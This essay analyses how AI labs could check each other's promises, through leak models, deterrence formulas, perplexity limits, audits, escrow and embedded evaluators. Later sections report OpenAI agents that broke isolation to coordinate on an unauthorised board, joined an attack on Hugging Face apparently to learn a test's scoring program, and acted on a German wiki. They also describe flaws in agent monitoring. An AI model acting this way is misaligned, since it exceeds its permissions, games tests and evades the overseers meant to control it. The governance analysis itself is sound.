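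The table also assumes that every disclosure reaches the rival, but a complaint to a manager or a confidential report to a regulator may not. If only one disclosure in four reaches the rival, 200 insiders have the same effect as 50, and the chance of exposure in a year falls from 63% to 22%. Compartmentalisation can reduce both n and h. If a lab cuts the number of witnesses from 200 to 20 and makes each half as likely to talk, the yearly chance falls from 63% to about 5%, even if every disclosure reaches the rival.

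### When everyone has the same reason to keep quiet

People who work together don't decide independently whether to reveal a breach. They signed the same contracts and saw the same colleagues lose their jobs, and they may all believe that the rival is cheating too.

Suppose there is an even chance that nobody at the lab will ever talk, and that otherwise each insider discloses at a rate of 0.01. The average rate is still 0.005, but the results change.

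| People who know | 1 year, independent | 1 year, shared silence | 5 years, independent | 5 years, shared silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 9% | 39% | 32% |
| 200 | 63% | 43% | 99% | 50% |
| 2,000 | Over 99% | 50% | Over 99% | 50% |

A shared reason to stay silent makes little difference in a small group, which would probably have kept the secret for a while anyway. In a large group, the chance of exposure can't exceed 50%, however many witnesses there are, because half the time they all have the same reason to say nothing. A rival that is reassured by the size of the other lab's staff may therefore be treating one shared decision as 2,000 independent ones.

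People can also become more willing to talk once others have, as happened at OpenAI after outsiders found the German wiki pages. But this mostly speeds up the second disclosure, and someone still has to make the first.

### How likely does exposure have to be?

A small chance of exposure can deter a secret breach if the lab would lose a lot by being exposed. In the testing game from the beginning, each lab scores 3 points a year while both keep the promise. A lab that secretly rushes scores 4, a gain of 1 point a year (call this g). Once its rival finds out and rushes too, both score 1, so the defector is 2 points a year worse off than if both had kept the promise (call this c).

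The breach is exposed at a yearly rate of λ = nh. The lab cares less about the future than the present, so with a *discount rate* of r, a point t years from now is worth e^(−rt) points today.

After t years the breach is still secret with probability e^(−λt). Adding up the gains over all future years, weighted by that probability and by the discount, gives:

expected gain = g / (r + λ)

If the lab paid the penalty from the first day, its total loss would be c/r. It avoids the part that falls while the breach is still secret, which is worth c/(r + λ). Subtracting one from the other gives:

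expected loss = c/r − c/(r + λ) = cλ / (r(r + λ))

Defection doesn't pay if the loss is larger than the gain. Multiplying both sides by r(r + λ) and dividing by c leaves a short condition:

λ > rg/c

In the testing game g/c is one half, so λ has to be more than half of r. A patient lab might have r = 0.1, so it values a point next year at about 90% of a point today. A hurried lab with r = 1 values next year's point at 37% of a point today, perhaps because it expects the race to be largely over within a year or two.

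| | Exposure rate needed | Witnesses needed at h = 0.005 | With 20 witnesses | With 200 witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient lab (r = 0.1) | Over 0.05 a year | More than 10 | Keeps its word | Keeps its word |
| Hurried lab (r = 1) | Over 0.5 a year | More than 100 | Defects | Keeps its word |

Twenty witnesses deter the patient lab, even though they give only a 10% chance of exposure in a year. This is the most encouraging result for informal verification, but it depends heavily on the penalty lasting forever. Competitors who want a deal badly enough to forgive each other quickly are easier to cheat. If the two labs repaired their agreement a year after the exposure, deterring the patient lab would take more than 105 witnesses, and deterring the hurried lab would take more than 158.

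### A head start that survives exposure

By the time its rival finds out, the lab that rushed may have a better model and more customers, and it keeps both. If that head start is worth k points a year from then on, exposure costs the lab only c − k a year, and the condition becomes:

λ > rg/(c − k)

A head start worth 1 point doubles the number of witnesses needed, to 20 for the patient lab and 200 for the hurried one. At 1.5 points, the numbers double again. At 2 points, the lab loses nothing if it is exposed, so no number of witnesses would deter it.

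A fixed k is a simplification, because a lab that hides a breach for longer builds a bigger head start. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this with two AI companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each company chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own slower pace. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid that risk by advancing no faster than safety research.

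Each company sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A company that secretly switches to full speed therefore builds a lead equal to the delay multiplied by the difference between full speed and the agreed pace. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and the delay is six months, the lead is three months' work at full speed. The rival then switches to full speed too, but it can't go any faster than that, so it never catches up.

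Whether the companies can sustain the slower pace depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, they can't sustain it however quickly they learn about each other. If the danger is high enough, cheating is too risky to be worthwhile, so they can sustain the slower pace however long learning takes. In between, they can sustain it only if the delay in learning about each other is no longer than a critical value. That value is very sensitive to the danger. With the growth and discount rates from one of the paper's examples and a constant yearly risk, raising the risk by a fifth (from 0.75 to 0.9) more than doubles the critical delay. Even when the companies could sustain the slower pace, both might still race.

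In this model, deployment always reveals the cheating, so leaks could help only by revealing it earlier. That assumption is fair for a secret training run that produces a visibly better AI system, but too optimistic for a skipped test, which customers may never discover.

### What a rumour is worth

So far, "exposure" has meant that the rival learns the truth. More often, the rival hears a rumour and has to judge how much to believe it. It can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, by comparing how often the rumour would circulate after a breach with how often it would circulate without one.

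In a hypothetical set of 1,000 three-month periods, the other lab breaks its promise in 100. Rumours of a breach follow 60 of those breaches (60%) and also circulate in 180 of the 900 honest periods (20%). A lab that hears a rumour should therefore raise its estimate of a breach from 10% to 25%, because 60 of the 240 rumours are true. If it hears nothing, it should lower its estimate to about 5%, because 40 of the 760 periods without a rumour contain a breach.

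A 25% chance of a breach is too low to justify rushing in the testing game. A lab that keeps waiting while its rival rushes scores 0 instead of the 1 it would get by rushing too. If it rushes against an honest rival, the agreement collapses and it scores 1 instead of 3. The second mistake loses twice as many points as the first, so rushing makes sense only if the chance of a breach is above two-thirds.

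One rumour isn't enough for that. A second independent rumour would raise the estimate to 50%, and a third to 75%, but ten articles that repeat one anonymous source count as a single rumour. A document that appears authentic can be stronger evidence than several rumours. If such documents surfaced after 30% of breaches and in only 0.5% of honest periods (because of forgery or misreading, say), one document would raise the estimate from 10% to 87%.

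Silence is reassuring only if people would have talked about a breach. In the exposure model, with 200 witnesses and no false rumours, a year of silence lowers the estimated probability of a breach from 10% to 4%. With 20 witnesses, three months of silence lowers it only to 9.8%, so a rival learns almost nothing from silence when few people could see a breach.

False rumours also weaken deterrence if labs act on them. Suppose that mistaken accusations end agreements at a yearly rate f, whether or not anyone has cheated. The condition for deterrence then becomes:

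λ > (r + f)g/c

False accusations have the same effect as impatience, because a lab has less reason to protect an agreement that may collapse anyway. If a false accusation ends the agreement every five years on average (f = 0.2), deterring the patient lab takes more than 30 witnesses instead of 10. Deterring the hurried lab, which already gives little weight to the distant future, takes more than 120 instead of 100.

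### A limit on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a kind of promise that insiders might find easier to check. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asked developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's tools for monitoring chains of thought.

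Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A lab first trains a language model to guess the next *token* (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*. The lab then tests the model on text it has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, as Raschka explains. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions.

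Pachocki published log-perplexity figures for OpenAI's models. The middle column below converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, and fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, and productive use of written reasoning |
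| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he cannot predict |

The proposal had no first limit or starting date, and it left open how anyone would measure the milestone and who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

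Perplexity misses progress made after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges. Teaching a model to reason step by step can greatly improve its abilities without lowering its perplexity. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have done little to slow OpenAI in those years, although perplexity has fallen steeply in 2026.

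### Can labs compare their scores?

Pachocki also concedes that perplexity is hard to compare across labs, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a 25% chance to the word that comes next. One treats the word as a single token, so its log-perplexity on that word is 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a 50% chance, so its average log-perplexity per token is 0.69, half the first model's score, even though both predict the word equally well.

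Differences in tokenization are a problem for an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so a simple comparison would make its models seem closer to any limit than they are. OpenAI employees answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that the difference was easy to adjust for. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring error per byte of text instead of per token. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, had already proposed another way to correct for differences in tokenization.

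Agreeing on the text is harder. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Few companies would want to share such a sample with competitors. If the labs used public text instead, some models might already have trained on it. Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model that is directly comparable with OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test and the two companies divide text in the same way. Suleyman called that access a special case.

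A lab could also cheat on the test. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a lab could easily worsen a model's perplexity without much harm to the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be easier to manipulate, but agreed that a lab could do this on a particular set of text if it tried. A defector would want an official score of 0.71 for a model as capable as one that scores 0.69.

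### What an insider could report about a perplexity limit

Suppose the labs solve these problems and agree not to go below 0.70 on a common test. An engineer at a lab that went below it could report the breach in one sentence: "Our base model scored 0.69 on the agreed test in March." That is much more specific than a complaint that the lab's controls are not "robust". People who run pretraining follow such scores closely, so a good number of them might know about the breach.

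The sentence is useful only with all its details. If she says just "0.69", a rival cannot tell whether she means the agreed test or one of the lab's own, or how the lab counted tokens. An honest lab whose private test happens to give low scores could then look like a cheat. Until labs use a common test, gossip about perplexity will produce many false rumours. A rival cannot easily check them, because it would need the probabilities that the unfinished base model gives to each token, and labs usually sell access only to finished models.

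Her number is also commercially valuable. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's scores showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, and labs normally treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times. She could reveal less by reporting only that the model was over the limit.

News that the lab had rigged the test would be more important than news of the score, but fewer employees would know about it. The exposure model gives a 22% chance that the breach comes out within three months if 200 people see the score, and a 2% chance if 20 people know about the rigging.

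Deterrence looks weak in this case because an exposed lab would keep the model, and much of its head start, unless the agreement required it to delete the model or stop using it. Pachocki warns that AI systems could make a rapid series of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, and a lab that believes this has good reason to hurry. With r = 1 and a head start worth 1 point a year, such a lab would keep its word only if more than 200 people could expose it.

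### Can rivals know too much about each other?

A leak about a breach often also reveals how advanced the lab is, and that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed how in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so each team can improve its chances of winning by taking fewer precautions. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0.

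A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does, where e stands for "enmity" and is unrelated to the e in the earlier formulas. A team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e = 1, and doesn't care which team wins safely when e = 0.

If everyone can see everyone's capability, the strongest team needs only a large enough margin to discourage the runner-up. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Close races are the most dangerous because the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell whether it is in a close race, so it has less reason to cut safety.

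Putting numbers into the paper's formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters a lot (μ = 2), full enmity (e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability matters little (μ = 0.5), moderate enmity (e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but real labs know a good deal about their own capability, so the other two columns are more relevant. In those columns, learning about rivals raises the danger in the first row and lowers it in the second. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more when capability and enmity both matter little, and otherwise keep their knowledge to themselves.

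*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models countries racing to build a dangerous military technology. Here too, information can have opposite effects, since countries that discover they are far apart in the race compete less, while those that discover they are close compete harder.

These results don't show that exposing a broken promise is harmful. In the 2013 model, the teams have no agreement to break, only one can win, and they learn only about each other's capability. A competitor learns little about how good a lab's model is from a report that the lab tested for three weeks instead of three months. But a leaked perplexity score measures the model's ability directly, so a competitor that hears "0.69" learns both that the other lab broke the limit and how close the race is.

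Labs may also need to know when a rival has slowed down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that would each prefer to stop developing if the other did. Each learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, which follows the same formula as exposure in the leak model. If news travels too slowly, a company that stops can't expect its rival to follow in time, so both may race until there is a disaster. Faster news usually helps, but when the companies only partly trust each other it can backfire at first, because each would rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped.

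Leaks are poorly suited to confirming that a lab has kept a promise. Few employees would risk their jobs to tell a reporter that, although one who sees her lab break a promise may feel she has to tell someone.

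## Can informal transparency replace formal verification?

People rarely leak the news that a lab kept its word, for example by running a test for the full three months, so leaks do little to help an honest lab whose rivals have heard a false rumour about it. Formal verification would let that lab show that it kept its word. But outsiders would need to inspect records or computers that the lab would rather keep private, and many of the tools for doing this securely don't exist yet. Labs therefore have good reason to ask whether they can manage without formal verification.

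### The case for relying on informal channels

Suppose three labs agree to test every new model for three months. If one of them tested for only three weeks, the other two might lose some customers but wouldn't be ruined. The labs hire from one another, reporters cover them closely, and each can respond to a breach with its next release. A small chance of exposure may then be enough to deter cheating. In the testing game, 20 witnesses deterred a patient lab even though they gave only a 10% chance of exposure in a year. The labs also wouldn't have to pay an inspector or argue about what the inspector may see.

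Wiblin makes the related argument that objecting staff, investigative reporters and well-informed critics have achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort, partly because companies fear that a bad reputation will cost them talent. He adds that events are moving too fast to wait for governments. But he is writing about public pressure on companies, which can work without anyone knowing whether a particular promise was kept.

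Governments have sometimes accepted agreements they couldn't check. According to Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, the great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. The Soviet Union then hid its biological weapons programme for more than 14 years. The great powers insisted on verification in the chemical weapons treaty, which took decades to negotiate.

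Before relying on informal channels, a lab should therefore consider what it would lose if a rival cheated undetected for a year. The loss may be tolerable if the rival only shortened a test, but probably not if it secretly trained a far better model.

### How verification researchers would use a lab's staff

Researchers who design formal verification schemes also want to use insiders, but they would ask them directly instead of waiting for someone to speak up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification for agreements between countries, each of which could check compliance on its own if fully built.

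Three of the layers monitor AI chips, using security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

The layers that rely on people assume that a large group can't easily collude without someone revealing it. Baker and colleagues found that companies had credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. Only some of them would know about any particular breach, and those who saw it might not know what their employer had promised or claimed.

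To solve that last problem, Baker and colleagues suggest confidentially showing employees what their employer has told the inspectors. It could work like this:

1. The lab loads its claims onto an ordinary computer. These might include its training code and a record of how it divided its chips among projects.
2. An employee reads the claims that concern her own work. A representative of the lab and one of the inspectors both watch her, but neither can see the screen. The inspectors therefore don't learn the lab's secrets, and the lab doesn't learn what she looked at.
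3. The inspectors take away only a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters calculated from the files. Changing a single letter in the files would almost certainly change the hash, so the inspectors can confirm that the lab showed its staff the same claims it made elsewhere.
4. In a private interview, the employee tells the inspectors whether the claims match what she knows.

This would help the infrastructure engineer who saw the oversized training run. She would only need to notice that the lab had declared half the computing power she saw it use, which wouldn't require reading the agreement or stealing a document.

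The lab could still punish her if it knew she had asked to see an inspector. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the lab regularly send all the relevant employees to an office the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit wouldn't give anyone away. If the lab left out some employees or sent impostors, the people who did attend could report that too.

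Interviews can also expose a breach that nobody means to reveal, because people who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources or intercept messages without the other side's cooperation.

### Would it work?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are the most optimistic about using staff for verification. They expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective and think countries could set them up within a year, while most technical methods need years of research. They also point out that people can judge whether a lab is keeping a loosely worded safety commitment. For example, an engineer who maintains a lab's internal controls can say whether they are "robust", which nobody could determine from a power sensor's readings.

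Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues are more sceptical. They consider a scheme in which each employee gives a single yes or no, and inspectors see only the combined answers. Even then, a government could hide the violation from everyone in the scheme, choose loyal people to carry it out, or threaten their families. Harack and colleagues therefore expect whistleblower programmes to help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in secret government projects. They think interviews could be more than sufficient when the stakes are low.

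Nobody has yet run such a programme for AI, so there is little evidence to settle the disagreement. Harack and colleagues' objection seems strongest for breaches that need only a few people, such as a change to a lab's training methods. It is weaker for a security failure that dozens of engineers can see.

Their objection also supports a broader argument against relying on insiders. A lab decides who works on a secret project, what they sign and who gets fired. The more it would gain from a breach, the more care it will take with these decisions, so insiders may be least likely to talk about the breaches that matter most. Koch and two co-writers draw a similar conclusion from OpenAI's conduct, arguing that under voluntary self-policing any leading AI company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest".

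Their criticism also applies to invited auditors, because a lab can choose what an auditor sees. This is one reason to use both formal and informal verification. Baker and colleagues point out that fooling a technical check takes helpers, each of whom is another potential witness. Suppose five people know about a secret training run, and hiding it from the power sensors would take another fifteen. At the disclosure rate used earlier (h = 0.005), five witnesses give about a 2% chance of exposure in a year, and twenty give about 10%, so the sensors would make a leak more likely even if the lab fooled them.

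### What changes when the parties are companies

All three reports are mainly about countries, and national intelligence is the hardest of their ideas to apply to companies. A lab that planted a spy in a competitor's office would risk criminal charges, and a government agency that learned of a breach might have no reason to tell the competitor.

Whistleblowing should be easier for lab employees than for people reporting on their own government. A company can dismiss or sue an employee, but it can't lawfully imprison her or threaten her family, and she can usually find another job. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering asylum to people who report on their government, but a lab employee is more likely to need a lawyer and a year's salary. In these respects, labs resemble the open settings where Harack and colleagues expect whistleblowing to help, although a lab project known to only five people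 may be as hard to see into as a secret government one.

Harack and colleagues also describe a *transparency-security tradeoff*, in which information that proves compliance may reveal something a rival can exploit. For example, an inspector who checks a biotechnology company for weapons work may learn its trade secrets, and this concern helped keep inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention. Harack and colleagues expect that methods secure enough for armies and intelligence agencies would usually protect commercial secrets too. That seems right, but a company may not want to pay for military-grade precautions to check a promise about testing.

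Companies can also leave an agreement more easily than governments can. A treaty can oblige a government to admit inspectors to every data centre in the country, but a lab that dislikes an inspector's questions can withdraw from a voluntary agreement. The agreement could at least make refusing an inspection a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

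### What computers could prove

A limit on computing power is one of the easier promises to check technically. Scher and Thiergart describe *compute accounting*, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and shows that the chips have too little time left for a forbidden training run.

For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. The lab declares how it used 6.9 million of them, and inspectors repeat a random sample of that work on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, about 300,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, which is too few for a forbidden run that needs 2 million.

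The calculation fails if the lab has a second data centre that the inspectors don't know about. A lab might also spread the run over many small sites, or find a way to train the same model with less computing power. Trusted computers for repeating the work would need to be built first, and the most precise sensors might have to go on every chip.

Rivals could use simpler tools to check the promise to test for three months. Harack and colleagues describe a *cryptographic escrow*, in which one side commits to information now and reveals it later. A lab could send its rivals a hash of its testing log every day for 90 days. The rivals would learn nothing about the model from the hashes alone. After the release, they would pick ten days at random, and the lab would show an auditor the logs for those days. The auditor would check that the logs produce the hashes the rivals already have.

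The lab could no longer invent three months of testing the night before the release. If it had really tested for only 21 days and faked the other 69, the chance that all ten picks fell on real days would be about one in 16 million. The auditor would have to be able to recognise a fake log, though, and a lab could still run weak tests for the full 90 days. Somebody would also have to write the fakes every day, and that person could talk. (An AI agent could write them instead, but somebody would have to give it the instructions.)

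Audits, technical measurements and *embedded evaluators* (outside assessors with access similar to that of the lab's employees) each have their own weaknesses.

| | Job moves, leaks and whistleblowers | Periodic audits | Embedded evaluators | Technical measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Anything an insider notices and will reveal | Records the auditor asks for | Much of what staff can see, within an agreed scope | Narrow facts about chips, models and files |
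| Speed | Days to many years | Usually months | Days to notice a problem, weeks or months to publish it | Fast once someone has built the tools |
| Proof | Often one person's word | Records that the lab itself keeps | Records, interviews and the evaluator's own tests | Strong, if nobody has tampered with the equipment |
| Cost | Little for the lab, a great deal for the person who talks | Fees and staff time | Staff, office space and security risks | Years of research, then equipment |
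| How a lab can suppress it | Dismissals, lawsuits and secrecy | Missing or false records | Narrow scope, redactions and limits on contact with staff | Tampering or hidden computers |

### What METR and Redwood learned about the Hugging Face attack

In summer 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The investigation is a useful test of invited access because readers can use Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* and METR's own account to compare what the investigators learned with what a leak might have revealed.

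METR and Redwood Research examined records of what the agents had done and written. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

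An employee could have told a reporter that OpenAI's agents were responsible, but she could hardly have established all this from memory. Hugging Face could study the intrusion from its side but could not see how the agents had planned it. METR published its findings a little over five weeks after OpenAI first realised its agents were probably to blame, whereas the public heard about the German wiki only after three to four months.

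However, OpenAI controlled the access, and Tomek Korbak, its main contact for METR, had argued before his dismissal that METR needed to see more.

The agents' messages are also much better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI's managers. An investigator who read every message on the agents' board would not have found the warnings about poor monitoring that two employees reportedly gave executives months earlier. She would have had to interview the employees or read the executives' correspondence.

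An investigation of one incident also does not cover the next. When a lab invites outsiders to investigate a known accident, it does not give them permission to look for unknown ones. It took a separate group of researchers, for example, to expose what OpenAI's agents had done on the German wiki.

METR and Redwood took part in a separate review, from 21 July to 11 August, of OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

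In three weeks the two researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what it had removed, though they expect more openness in future reviews. A rival lab that read the summary would have learned that OpenAI's monitoring had been flawed, but not whether the missing details showed a broken commitment.

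### Have the labs kept their promises about evaluators?

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Under the White House accord's timetable, every signatory has until 31 December to hire an external auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced several arrangements.

| Lab and assessor | What the assessor examines | Main limitation |
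|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Models, safety practices and incidents | Six people for a whole lab |
| Anthropic: Accenture, a consulting firm | Training, deployment and safety practices | Already has a business partnership with Anthropic |
| Anthropic: SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit | Narrow questions | Needs Anthropic's permission to publish |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months |
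| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | No broad survey of misbehaviour |
| OpenAI: Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Problems during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing. It can ask METR to leave out certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, but METR can disclose the omission and say whether it thinks it was justified.

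If Anthropic had promised to test for three months, METR's researchers could probably find the schedule, ask the evaluators about it and publish the answer. A rival could then learn of a breach without a leak. But METR can investigate only a limited number of things. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that the large banks Anthropic compared itself to have whole teams of resident examiners.

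Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but random checks can make a small team more useful. If a lab has falsified five of its 100 compliance records and METR checks ten at random, METR has a 42% chance of picking at least one false record. The lab can't know which ten METR will choose, so it can't safely falsify any record. This works only if METR can choose the records itself and can recognise a false one.

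Accenture's business ties to Anthropic raise a different problem. Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a lab while doing other significant business with it. An evaluator that could lose a large contract may hesitate to publish bad findings, even if nobody asks it to withhold them.

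OpenAI's agreements with four organisations fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, whose group found the agents on the German wiki, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work.

thezvi identifies the more important gap for rival labs. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They could show that OpenAI's models deceive their monitors, which would be worth knowing, but they would not show that OpenAI had cut a test from three months to three weeks. METR had proposed a wider survey that included internal incidents, with the Hugging Face attack as its example.

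OpenAI presented the agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the accord, and thezvi finds that plausible. Under the accord, an outside auditor is to assess whether a company's controls work, which involves much less than giving outsiders an employee's access. OpenAI also describes the assessments as a first phase. It has agreed in outline to a broader METR review of its monitoring and intends to give Transluce more access in early 2027.

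### Designs between a leak and an inspection

A group of labs that wanted more than rumours but weren't ready for inspections could try several less demanding arrangements. Most depend on the kind of exception to confidentiality agreements described earlier, which lets staff reveal which promise their lab broke, when and by how much. The exception does very little harm to an honest lab. Without it, an employee might break her contract by answering an inspector's questions.

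The labs could then set up a shared ombudsman, an independent office that takes reports from the staff of every lab in the agreement. It could ask the accused lab for records and tell the others only whether the lab had kept its promise. That would give the infrastructure engineer a safer way to inform a rival than telling it herself. Like the nonprofit Psst, the office could also match reports from employees who each know only part of what happened.

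METR is already something like a shared assessor, since it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But it has a separate agreement with each company, and its work at OpenAI is much narrower. An ombudsman would need the same powers at every lab and the freedom to talk to any employee without telling the employee's managers.

Funding the office would also be difficult. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, observes in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that nobody has settled who will fund outside evaluators. If the labs pay year by year, any of them can threaten to stop after an unwelcome finding. They could avoid this by paying several years' costs into a common fund at the start.

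Labs could also ask staff to sign statements about particular facts. The evaluator might sign one that reads, "Testing of this model began on 1 March and ended on 31 May." If testing ended in the third week of March, she would have to lie, refuse to sign or report the discrepancy. Signing a false statement is harder than saying nothing, and if she refused, the ombudsman would know what to investigate.

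The statements would have to be specific and come from people who know the facts. A vice-president could honestly sign a statement that she was "not aware of any breach" if nobody had told her about the three-week test. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so a refusal is also informative.

An employee who is leaving has less to fear from her managers, so the ombudsman could interview everyone who leaves certain teams. If it interviewed all of them for the same length of time, attending would not look like an accusation. But exit interviews are a slow way to detect a breach. Retention figures for Anthropic and OpenAI imply that the labs lose 11% to 18% of their staff a year. At that rate, if 20 people know about a breach, only two to four of them will leave within a year, and on average fewer than one will leave within three months.

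The regular interviews that Baker and colleagues propose would be faster. If each of the 20 witnesses had a 5% chance of revealing the breach when asked in private, one round of interviews would expose it 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). If the rivals waited for somebody to come forward, the chance within three months would be only 2% at the disclosure rate used earlier. With five witnesses, one round would expose the breach 23% of the time. The 5% is a guess, and it would be much lower if all the witnesses had the same reason to stay silent. But the comparison suggests that labs could learn a lot more from their rivals' employees by arranging for someone to ask them.

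Rewards might persuade more people to answer. Baker and colleagues would pay only when investigators can confirm an allegation, since a reward for any accusation would encourage false ones. A private agreement between labs produces no fines to share, so the labs would need another source of money. For example, each lab could leave a deposit with a neutral party and lose it if someone proved a breach. Part of the deposit would go to the employee who reported the breach.

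A deposit would also help to deter breaches. If a lab also loses a deposit of B points when its breach comes out, the earlier condition for deterrence, λ > rg/(c − k), becomes:

λ > rg/(c − k + rB)

Suppose the deposit is 3 points, which is what a lab earns in one honest year. The number of witnesses needed for the hurried lab (r = 1) then changes as follows.

| Head start the lab keeps | Witnesses needed without a deposit | Witnesses needed with a deposit |
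|---|---|---|
| None | More than 100 | More than 40 |
| 1 point a year | More than 200 | More than 50 |
| 2 points a year | No number is enough | More than 66 |

The deposit makes the most difference when the lab would otherwise keep everything it gained by cheating. But the model assumes that the lab loses its deposit whenever it is exposed, and no lab would agree to give up a year's earnings because of a rumour. Somebody would have to examine the records and decide whether the breach happened, so the labs would still need a formal investigation after an informal tip.
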